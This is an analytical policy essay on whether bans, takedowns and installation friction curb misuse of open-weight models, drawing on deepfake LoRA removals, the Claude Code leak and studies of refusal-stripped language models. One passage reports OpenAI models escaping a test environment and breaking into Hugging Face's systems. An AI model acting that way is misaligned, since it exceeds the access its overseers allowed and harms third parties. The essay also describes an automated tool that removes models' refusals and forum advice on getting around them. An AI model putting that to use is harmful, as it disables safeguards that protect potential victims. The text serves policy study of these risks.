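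Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the following month, sums up the supporters' case as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The letter does not contain this slogan or any attempt to prove that restrictions would fail to keep weights from attackers. Stout comes much closer to making that case. He points out that people can copy weights at almost no cost and have already spread them around the world, which makes weights far harder to control than bulky machinery. He also finds gaps in the law. The US government can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company, but this does not stop an American from downloading the company's public files. Freely published software also generally falls outside the export rules.

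If Stout is right, a ban would work best on people who obey it, including those in businesses, universities and security teams. Some of these users reduce harm, but the population example left them out. Suppose 500 defenders also use the model and each lowers the expected number of severe events by 0.0002. If a restriction takes the model away from 80 per cent of them, the expected number rises by 0.08, which cancels the entire benefit of turning away casual seekers.

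The supporters' best evidence is an attack that happened the same month. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya stresses that these were closed models that OpenAI had deliberately made less likely to refuse, while the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. Similarly, a software executive says in Cybernews's *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face turned to open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

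The episode shows that defenders can need open weights in an emergency. It less clearly supports unrestricted release, because it also shows what a capable model may do with weakened refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights can weaken its refusals. Giving vetted defenders special access to closed models might meet the same need. Mishcon de Reya prefers tiered access with real accountability to either unrestricted local models or a closed system.

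### The case that barriers reduce misuse

NTIA collected the arguments for restriction two years earlier, after receiving 332 public comments. Its summary of the options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, records the argument that limiting access to models trained on biological data could raise the barrier to entry for biological weapons. According to the full report, weights might lower that barrier for non-experts because removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer resources and less knowledge than training a new model. For someone who has the weights, it is also easier than getting around a closed model's safeguards.

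NTIA judged these arguments by marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to that from closed models, other technologies and already published weights. It found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Two of its observations count against friction after release: restrictions work best on models that have not yet spread, and the risks will persist if other countries with capable developers do not impose similar restrictions.

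Some of NTIA's evidence is now out of date. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model helped with biological or chemical weapons more than information already on the internet did. In November 2026 Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold at which they could do harm. Ding and Anderson report his remark in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They also report that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open weights, against organisations in 14 countries. This finding shows that real attackers use open weights when these are easy to get, but not how many would have given up if the weights had been harder to get.

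In late July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected commentators' description of the company as the main opponent of open weights. In an Anthropic statement, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to reduce misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He and Stout agree that such a restriction would deter the wrong people.

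Amodei wrote that open weights may be riskier than closed models, partly because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to be global to be effective. If a dangerous model is never released, people who want it cannot get it by trying repeatedly, unless somebody steals the weights or trains an equivalent.

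He also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, when a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Copies of that model would help the attacker far more than the defender. The signatories' argument is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender can sometimes repair a software flaw within hours of finding it.

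Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has since said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, answered in November that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His reply does not really address the concern about misuse, because a company can fix a flaw in a model it runs itself but not in the copy on a criminal's computer, and the criminal may see the flaw as an advantage.

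Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones, and Hugging Face's business is hosting them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes restrictions on other grounds, arguing that the greater danger at present is that a government favouring one kind of model over another will harm innovation and liberty.

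The camps disagree less about friction than their public quarrel suggests. Mishcon de Reya, which is critical of Anthropic, grants that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but says it does very little against anyone able to train or steal a model. The firm also allows that closed weights may give defenders more time, as Stout says export controls may. How much that helps depends on whether defenders would use the time well.

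Chinese developers have recently begun to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. These steps followed a draft government plan to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A determined seeker who downloads Hy4 gets a less useful model, however persistent he is, unless someone can cheaply restore the lost functions by fine-tuning.

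Astral Codex Ten is neutral and would rather wait. It notes that most terrorists who have tried biological weapons were bad at it, and that the median death toll of the incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI would probably double the deadliness of such attacks before increasing it a thousandfold, so a small attack would come first and push governments into a ban. The post admits that attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly, so the small attack might never come.

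Another problem with waiting is that people would still have their copies of the model used in the first attack, even if a ban then restricted future models. Anyone who could do more harm with those weights would not need to download them again.

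## What happened when AI models and code were taken down from the sites that hosted them?

In 2025, Civitai removed thousands of models that imitated real people. Researchers had counted such models a few months earlier, and others looked for copies afterwards.

### Deepfake models before the ban

Uploaders on Civitai tag their models, and in *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used the "Celebrity" tag to find models that imitate real people. By December 2024 the site had 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

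About 80 per cent of the models were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). A LoRA is a small file of extra weights that runs together with a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and is made by fine-tuning that model on pictures of one subject. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer, so a person who loses access to a LoRA can often replace it.

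Hawkins and colleagues also sorted models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found about 2,000 deepfake models. About 96 per cent imitated women, and about nine in ten were on Civitai. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them if the pictures advertising the model were not explicit.

Downloads were spread across many victims. The 100 most popular celebrity models accounted for just under 10 per cent of all downloads, so removing only those would have achieved little. Uploads were more concentrated. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, half had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow the creation of new models.

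### The new rules of April and May 2025

On 23 April 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned several sexual themes and depictions of self-harm. It left models of real people on the site for about another month before banning them. In the meantime, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it stopped creators from earning money on such content and made it harder to find.

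Losing income from the site probably mattered little to most creators. Hawkins and colleagues had calculated that all tips ever paid for celebrity models on Civitai totaled about $1,500.

On 22 May, Civitai introduced a full ban on models and images based on real people, however innocent, and gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files (*Policy Update*, 2025). The company said it had to complete the ban that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

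Such a broad ban is easier to enforce, because moderators don't have to guess whether an uploader intended pornographic use. But announcing it in advance gave determined users time to save what they wanted.

### Where the models went

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made the widest count of harmful image models so far. They searched eight hubs for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules and used GPT-5 to sort the results by how uploaders described them. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for harmful services. Two people checked a sample of 500 and found the sorting right 90 per cent of the time. The search would have missed models whose descriptions gave no hint of their purpose, so Wang and colleagues treat the total as a minimum.

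Their definition of harmful covers anything that at least one of seven hubs prohibited or restricted, so a model can count as harmful even on a site that allows it. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images and 38 per cent were for copyrighted characters and similar material, with some models in both groups. Only 935 were for imitating real people.

The largest monthly rise came in April 2025. About 62 per cent of that month's new entries appeared on an archive site set up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other hubs removed. Of those entries, 79 per cent came from Civitai and appeared on 24 April, the day after it announced its first set of new rules.

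This move happened four weeks before Civitai banned models of real people, so it cannot have been a response to the ban. Wang and colleagues suggest that the April rules led developers to choose a more permissive site. But the archive itself copies listings from other hubs, and a bulk import by its operators would produce the same one-day jump. If that happened, a few determined people preserved the models for everyone else.

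New uploads of harmful models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the rules failed to discourage uploaders, because Wang and colleagues collected the data up to a year later, and models that Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from both months.

After the May ban, users organised on Discord to save the models of real people. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The share saved could be higher, since people may have put other models elsewhere. The 5,000 could also account for more than 15 per cent of past downloads if users saved the most popular models first.

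Many creators moved to Tensor.Art, a similar hub, but in July it too restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to host their work. Hugging Face also removed some of the re-uploaded material. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* later found that most of the users it had identified in an earlier investigation still had accounts, but some or all of their content was gone.

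In Britain, blocking 19 pirate sites at once affected legal viewing more than blocking one did. The image hubs instead acted one after another over several months, which gave people time to move files from each site to the next.

### How many banned models survived?

The study by Wang and colleagues reports that 40.76 per cent of the harmful models were mirrored across hubs. This figure makes takedowns look weaker than the data can show, because it mostly reflects one archive site. The researchers counted each copy of a model as a separate entry, and 9,760 of their 23,947 entries were copies a hub had taken from elsewhere. The archive accounts for 8,318 of these, because everything on it comes from other hubs. On the remaining seven hubs, only 1,442 of 15,629 entries, or 9 per cent, were such copies.

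The other percentage, 11.99, is the share of the archive's 8,318 entries made up by 997 models that originally came from Civitai, which no longer had them. The paper's summary describes it as the share of harmful models that remain accessible after a ban on their original site, which suggests a share of all 23,947 entries in the study. The 997 are 4.2 per cent of that total.

Neither 12 nor 4.2 per cent is the survival rate of banned models. If *S* is the number of banned models that people can still get somewhere and *V* is the number that have vanished everywhere, then

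survival rate = *S* / (*S* + *V*)

Wang and colleagues found 997 survivors (*S*) on one site, but they could not count *V*, the models that had vanished from every hub, because those do not appear in a search. The survival rate would be 91 per cent if *V* were 100 and 10 per cent if it were 9,000. *S* is uncertain too, since people may hold copies in private groups or on their own disks, and some uploaders may have withdrawn their models without being told to.

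To measure the survival rate, researchers would need to take a list of models from before the ban and search for each one afterwards. The 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues identified would be a good starting list, but nobody appears to have published such a search.

Those 34,439 models can't be compared directly with the 935 that Wang and colleagues found for imitating real people, because the two studies searched differently. Hawkins and colleagues searched by tag, while Wang and colleagues searched by keywords such as "nudify". A model titled only with an actress's name could easily appear in the earlier count and not in the later one. Some of the decline is probably real, because the main hub no longer permits these models, but the two counts don't show that the ban removed nearly all of them.

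### Did people stop using the models?

Even an exact survival rate would not measure how many people obtained the files. A model can survive on an archive that almost nobody visits, or disappear after everyone who wanted it has downloaded it.

No published study seems to compare downloads, searches or image output for the banned models before and after the ban. The download counts in *Deepfakes on Demand* stop five months before the ban. Those in the later study are running totals from a year after the ban, so they do not show when people downloaded the models. Image output is even harder to measure because people run the models on their own computers, and Hawkins and colleagues doubt that such statistics will ever be easy to get. Nobody has followed individual users as Danaher and colleagues followed film pirates, so the share of casual seekers who gave up is unknown.

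The archive's higher download counts may not mean that users followed the removed models there. Models on the archive averaged 23,023 downloads each, against 1,549 on Civitai, and Wang and colleagues infer that the archive is important in spreading harmful models. But the archive mainly lists files on other sites, so its totals may include downloads made on those sites, perhaps before any removal. A few very popular models could also raise the average a great deal; the most popular in the whole study had 19 million downloads.

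Figures on abuse do not show whether the ban had an effect either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, which found 26,362 per cent more photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The ban took effect midway through this period, but video generators were improving so quickly that their progress would hide any effect it had.

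Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless argue that friction meaningfully reduces harm even when it cannot prevent all misuse. Their best evidence comes from the years when friction fell. People could already fake sexual images with Photoshop, but it took time and skill. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, and hobbyists soon built tools that let beginners imitate a chosen person from a few photographs. Communities devoted to such images formed within months. The main American hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

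This history suggests that many people who make such images are casual seekers who would not have bothered when it was difficult. Making access difficult again would not necessarily bring the numbers back down, because by 2025 many users had the general models, the software and some practice, and removing a LoRA from Civitai takes none of these away.

How blocked users respond depends on how well a general model can replace the one they wanted. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the specialised models and 18 general ones on 34 harmful prompts, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own category, compared with 3.07 for the general ones. With a gap this small, someone who wants generic sexual or violent pictures may hardly notice the loss of a specialised model.

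A general model will not have learned a particular private person's face, so someone who wants pictures of that person usually needs something more, such as a LoRA trained on them or a service that works from a photograph. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study in which the non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image tools that run on Hugging Face itself and found that some can make sexual deepfakes. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the harmful models to entries on two commercial services that run models for their customers. Hosted tools like these are easy for casual users, but they are also easier to shut down than downloaded weights.

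### Copies and hosts

Suppose that 20 copies of a model exist and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being taken down. If the removals are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.88

If moderators have a 90 per cent chance of removing each copy, there is therefore an 88 per cent chance that at least one copy survives. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of removing each copy.

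The calculation assumes that copies are deleted independently of one another, which is wrong if many copies are on the same host. Suppose instead that the 20 copies are spread evenly over a few hosts, and that each host has a 90 per cent chance of deleting all its copies and a 10 per cent chance of deleting none.

| Number of hosts | Copies on each host | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|---|
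| 20 | 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 5 | 34% |
| 2 | 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |

In every row, two copies survive on average, but with one host there is a 10 per cent chance that all 20 survive and a 90 per cent chance that none do.

The real archive depends on relatively few hosts and people. Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of its entries to files on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them to 942 repositories. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files. These duplicates protect against the loss of one account, but not against Hugging Face searching for such collections and deleting them all. About 31 per cent of the archive's entries had no direct download link, only links to a model's page on another hub.

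Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share digital fingerprints of the models they ban, so that each hub can find and remove its own copies. This would raise the chance of removing any one copy and make removals happen together, as in the lower rows of the table. It would miss some copies because an altered file no longer matches its original's fingerprint, which is also a problem with repackaged copies of language models. The archive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, so it might well ignore a shared list, but the hubs that store its files would find the list harder to ignore if they had agreed to it.

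Private copies weaken the case for takedowns further. The table gives the chance that a model survives one round of removals, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it again later. Moderators have to keep removing copies for as long as someone is willing to re-upload them.

### Finding a surviving copy

A copy is of use to a new seeker only if he can find it. The chance that he gets a banned model is roughly

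chance that a copy survives × chance that he finds a surviving copy

Suppose a casual seeker has a 5 per cent chance of finding a surviving copy and a determined one has an 80 per cent chance. With the 88 per cent from the example, the casual seeker would get the model about 4 per cent of the time and the determined one about 70 per cent. The 5 and 80 per cent are invented, but the example shows how a takedown that fails to destroy a model could still keep it from most people who look for it.

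On Civitai, a visitor could type in a name, look at sample pictures and download the model. The copies on Hugging Face are much harder to find by name, since 80 per cent of the repositories behind the archive had no description or an empty one. Most casual seekers would need the archive's listings to connect a person's name to a file. The archive thus functions much like MegafilmesHD, the Brazilian link site. Closing the archive would leave the files on Hugging Face but make many of them very hard to find.

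A missing description hides a file from casual visitors, but it also helps the file stay online by hiding it from the moderators and users who might report it. Wang and colleagues point out that Hugging Face relies heavily on such reports.

Screening models at upload avoids some of these problems because the hub never offers the file for download. Hawkins and colleagues cite an update in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, while removing only 5 to 10 uploaded models a month. They found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and take this as a sign that active enforcement can work. But the blocked uploaders still had their files and could try a less careful site.

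### The leak of Claude Code

Copies spread even faster in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained the software that connects the model to a user's files and tools and manages what the model reads, but no model weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported on 31 March that people had copied the code across GitHub within hours.

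Late that day, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under American copyright law, which requires a site to act quickly on a rights holder's complaint if it is to avoid liability. The notice was about one repository that held the leak and nearly 100 forks, which are personal copies that stay linked to the original. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. According to Ars Technica, GitHub explained that Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks in the network infringed its copyright. Under a rule it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub disables forks along with their parent repository only if the notice explicitly includes them.

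The rest of the network included many lawful forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. One developer's fork contained no leaked code, only a small change he had proposed, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Jenkins (2026) recounts in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the others. Those 97 repositories were fewer than one in 80 of the ones GitHub had disabled.

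Because so many of the 8,100 repositories were lawful forks, nobody can infer from that number how many copies of the leak existed or what share GitHub removed. Some reports, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, still treated it as a measure of how far the leak had spread.

The takedown did not stop people from getting much the same software. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of the leaked program in Python and published the result on GitHub, where it was still available a month later. About 100,000 people bookmarked it within a day, before the takedowns, according to O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes the rewrite as a reaction to the takedowns, while Jenkins writes that developers were anticipating Anthropic's response. Whichever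 came first, a casual seeker needed no persistence, because the substitute was on the same site as the original and more widely discussed.

Copyright was a poor tool for preventing this. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that copyright protects code as written, but people may generally study how a program works and write something similar. It is also unclear how far copyright covers code written by an AI model, and Claude had reportedly written about 90 per cent of Claude Code. A developer who regretted releasing an open-weight model would usually be in an even weaker position, because they would have already given everyone permission to copy it.

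Weights are also harder to replace than code. A programmer can read source code and express the same ideas in another language, but nobody can read billions of numbers and write out an equivalent set. They would have to train another model, which for a leading language model takes enormous computing power and a skilled team. If moderators removed every copy of such a model, most people could not rebuild it. A LoRA of an actress, like Claude Code, is easier to replace, because someone with 20 photographs can make a new one the same day.

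The Claude Code case also gives some idea of how fast removal can harm other people. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 copyright takedown notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. That was 50 per cent more repositories than the year before. These totals do not show how many removals were mistaken, but a notice that covers a whole network of repositories can easily include people who copied nothing they shouldn't have.

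A model hub would face the same difficulty if it removed every derivative of a dangerous model, since some derivatives might be harmless or even safer than the original. GitHub could restore the wrongly disabled forks within hours because Anthropic identified the 97 repositories it meant. Civitai deliberately banned even innocent models of real people, so their makers could not appeal on the grounds that the ban had covered their models by mistake.

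## Does ease of finding and running a modified language model decide how widely it is used?

A model can stay online and still be of no use to most people who want it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability (whether a developer has released a model) from accessibility (whether people have what they need to use it). Accessibility depends on resourcing (the cost of hardware and computing time), technical usability (how easily someone can install, run and adapt the model) and utility (such as whether it works well in the user's language).

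In early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, while much smaller models ran on a personal computer. Models also differ in how easy they are to use, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that a simple chat window helps malicious people with little technical skill too.

*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025), a talk Solaiman gave as Hugging Face's head of global policy, mentions an attacker who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump building in January 2025. He had worked on his plans with ChatGPT, a closed model that refuses many harmful requests. Solaiman attributes this to how easy ChatGPT is for a non-technical person to use. He was determined to carry out the attack, but apparently didn't need a particular model. Someone like him might never bother with an open-weight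 model that was awkward to install, even if it never refused a request.

### Counting models, copies and applications

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces modified language models from the people who make them to the software that uses them. Researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave them 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the repositories and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 derivative models with their refusals removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

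Each derivative has 2.4 copies on average. The average is high partly because other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 derivatives. Without that account, the average is about 1.9.

The researchers also searched GitHub for software built around such models. From 44,705 candidates, they kept 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to such a model. Of these, 37 per cent are general chatbots, 16 per cent are cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent are programs for processing documents.

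10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of refusals. It could therefore include a program for writing erotic fiction, which is legal in many countries.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower share of malicious applications a year earlier. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used models without safeguards. They considered most of them benign and 14, or 6 per cent, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or stories with sexual or otherwise offensive content, including one that imitated Hitler, and none was a hacking tool. At 6 per cent, the later collection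 would contain about 100 malicious applications, not 411. Criminal use may have grown since, but different definitions and the unchecked sorting could easily explain much of the gap.

### Did easier installation bring in unskilled users?

People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The number began to climb in mid-2025, several months before a surge in new derivatives, so the surge cannot have started the climb. 10a Labs connects the rise with Ollama, a free program whose registry was maturing at about that time and lets a user install a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 per cent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 per cent.

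The choice of models fits this explanation. A single family of modified models powers 499 of the applications, or 30 per cent, mainly because Ollama's registry offers it by default, according to 10a Labs. Models from the account with 192 derivatives and some 1,800 copies power only 109. If supply decided use, that account's models should power many more.

But software of every kind built on language models was multiplying at the same time. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the company's annual report, counted more than 1.1 million public repositories that used a language-model development kit. People had created 693,867 of them in the previous 12 months, and GitHub gives the annual growth as 178 per cent. If the monthly number of new applications for modified models had merely grown at that rate for 18 months, it would have reached

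30 × 2.78<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 139

That is near the bottom of the range 10a Labs observed, so Ollama could explain little or nothing at the low end of the range and about a quarter of the total at the high end. The calculation is rough because GitHub's 178 per cent may refer to the total number of repositories rather than the number created each month, which could have grown faster or slower.

Writing an application had also become easier. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports another record year as developers build software with AI agents. Some people who published a chatbot in late 2025 would probably have lacked the skill or patience to write one in mid-2024, whatever models they could install. Ollama's presence in 43 per cent of the applications also doesn't prove that it attracted anyone, because it is a common way to run ordinary open-weight models too. The figure would be more informative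 if compared with Ollama's share among ordinary applications.

A better test would take modified models that Ollama added to its registry at different times and compare the use of each one, before and after its listing, with the use of similar models that Ollama did not list. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence is consistent with ease driving use, but the general boom could also explain it.

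The figures are even weaker evidence about unskilled users, because the people who write these applications can program. The applications may still serve people who can't. At least 110 of them refer to the messaging service Telegram, where anyone who can send a message can use a modified model.

Websites are even easier to use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on models without safeguards, including 37 for role-play with sexual or other adult themes and 10 for hacking or malicious code. One erotic role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom paid between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. By comparison, the 1,643 GitHub applications have about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. Stars are bookmarks, and many users never leave one, but most of these programs probably have a small audience. A single popular website could have more users than hundreds of them combined,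 so the number of applications is a poor guide to the number of people using them.

Some unskilled people get help instead of finding an easy-to-use product. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving models without safeguards among 16,106 on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced members explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. One member posted a script to do it. Although 32 listings is a small number, one good set of instructions can help many readers.

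Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI and asked how to get around a model's refusals. Another user recommended a tool that removes them. Deleting modified models from a hub's search results would have made no difference to this person, who got the answer by asking, but a casual seeker who only searched the hub might have given up.

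### What downloads can and cannot measure

Downloads seem to be a closer measure of use than applications are. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 43.1 million downloads up to September 2025 across 8,608 repositories of modified language models on Hugging Face. One ordinary model small enough to run on a home computer had 38.4 million by itself.

The total number of downloads depends heavily on what counts as a modified model. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models, or about 179 million in all. Their list includes models that never had proper safeguards, and the five most popular, all well-known general models, account for a third of the downloads. Most people who downloaded those five probably weren't looking for a model that would refuse nothing.

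Compressed copies of a model need less memory, so they run on cheaper computers. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, the opposite of what we would expect if ease of running a model decided how widely people use it. Across Hugging Face as a whole, compressed models account for about 4 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

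The 10.1 per cent figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj treated a repository as uncompressed unless its description indicated otherwise. He also found that one account was responsible for 21.5 per cent of all the downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest repackager. Both figures can be right only if more than half of that account's downloads were of uncompressed models.

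Download counts also reflect machines more than people. Someone who rents a fresh cloud computer each day may download the same full-size model every time, while a hobbyist downloads a compressed copy once and uses it for a year. If one company downloads a full-size model 1,000 times and 100 hobbyists each download a compressed copy once, compressed copies account for 9 per cent of downloads but 99 per cent of users. Hugging Face does not publish the number of distinct users, and its counts would miss people who installed a copy hosted by Ollama. The low share of downloads is therefore weak evidence against the view that ease matters, just as the growth in applications is weak evidence for it.

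Most modified models are small enough that hardware is not much of an obstacle. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which fits on a mid-range graphics card. He also tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for five unmodified models. The smaller modified models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones, though a compliant answer may still be wrong.

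For larger models, a user can pay someone else to supply the hardware. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on a major service that sells access to many companies' models. 10a Labs has since described a company that sells access to several modified models, starting at 20 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. Such a service removes the friction of buying hardware and installing a model, although the company can still cut off a customer.

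### Could friction slow the making of derivatives?

Until late 2025, removing a language model's refusals took specialist knowledge. Then a developer released a free tool that automates the work and can finish in a few minutes. 10a Labs counted about 89 new derivatives a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, so new publishers were appearing about three times as fast as before.

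The tool's rapid uptake is the best evidence in the study that difficulty had been holding people back. None of the derivatives published in October 2025 showed signs of the tool, but in November it accounted for 132, more than half of that month's total. The jump does not seem to continue an older trend, since Sokhansanj had noticed growth slowing in the months before September.

The tool does not explain the whole increase. In early 2026, people used it for 54 per cent of new derivatives. If that share applies to the monthly average of 338, about 155 a month were made in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may have been made with the tool but not labelled, because more than a third of all the derivatives carry no record of the exact method or software. Others may reflect the release of popular new base models or a general rise in interest. The earlier average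 includes the quiet months at the start of 2024, so it exaggerates how abruptly production changed.

If difficulty held producers back, a hub could in principle slow them down again, for instance by deleting derivatives or requiring uploaders to identify themselves. But this would restore the old conditions only if it added as much work as automation has removed. Suppose that making and publishing a derivative used to take 20 hours, including learning how, and now takes half an hour. (These numbers are invented.) New rules that added five hours would make the job eleven times as long as it is now, but still little more than a quarter as long as it used to be.

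The people who gave up would also be the least productive. According to 10a Labs, 61 per cent of producers have published only one derivative. If friction had deterred all of them, there would have been about 640 fewer derivatives, or 19 per cent of the total. Just 22 accounts made 31 per cent of all derivatives. One of them used the tool to modify 72 different base models in 79 days. A producer who works at that speed could put up with a lot of inconvenience, or write a program to handle it.

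Automation has probably turned some casual producers into regular ones. People who use the tool have published an average of 4.6 derivatives each, compared with 2.1 for those who use an older retraining method, and fewer of them stop after their first. They may have been keener from the start, but they have also had much less time to publish.

Automation also weakens the case for removing derivatives because anyone able to run the tool can download the developer's original model, which hubs have strong reason to keep, and make a derivative at home. A takedown delays that person by only a few minutes. It is a bigger obstacle for people who don't know about the tool or can't follow its instructions, since a ready-made copy or a website may be their only practical option.

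A hub could also remove the tool. Its developer told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that he is working to keep it available if platforms such as Hugging Face take down models that don't refuse requests. His motives are political. He regards AI as a tool like a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He is clearly a determined supplier, so he can supply many casual users as long as they can find him.

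Friction could still affect the delay between the release of a new base model and the first modified copy that an ordinary person can run. A month's delay might give defenders time to prepare, whereas the hundredth derivative of an old model adds very little. 10a Labs does not report this delay. Now that a tool can modify a model in minutes, the delay may depend mostly on how soon somebody with suitable hardware decides to try.

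### Pressure on a few repackagers

More than a thousand accounts make derivatives, but three accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies (36, 11 and 4 per cent). The third identifies itself as part of the same team as the first, so this majority may come from two operations. The largest account works semi-automatically and takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the chain and reasons that changes there would affect availability more than action against individual producers would.

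Moderating three accounts would be easier than moderating a thousand, but removing most of the copies might not remove most of the models. If each model had one copy from the three large accounts and another from somebody else, banning all three accounts would halve the number of copies without making any model unavailable. 10a Labs does not report how many models exist in compressed form only on those accounts.

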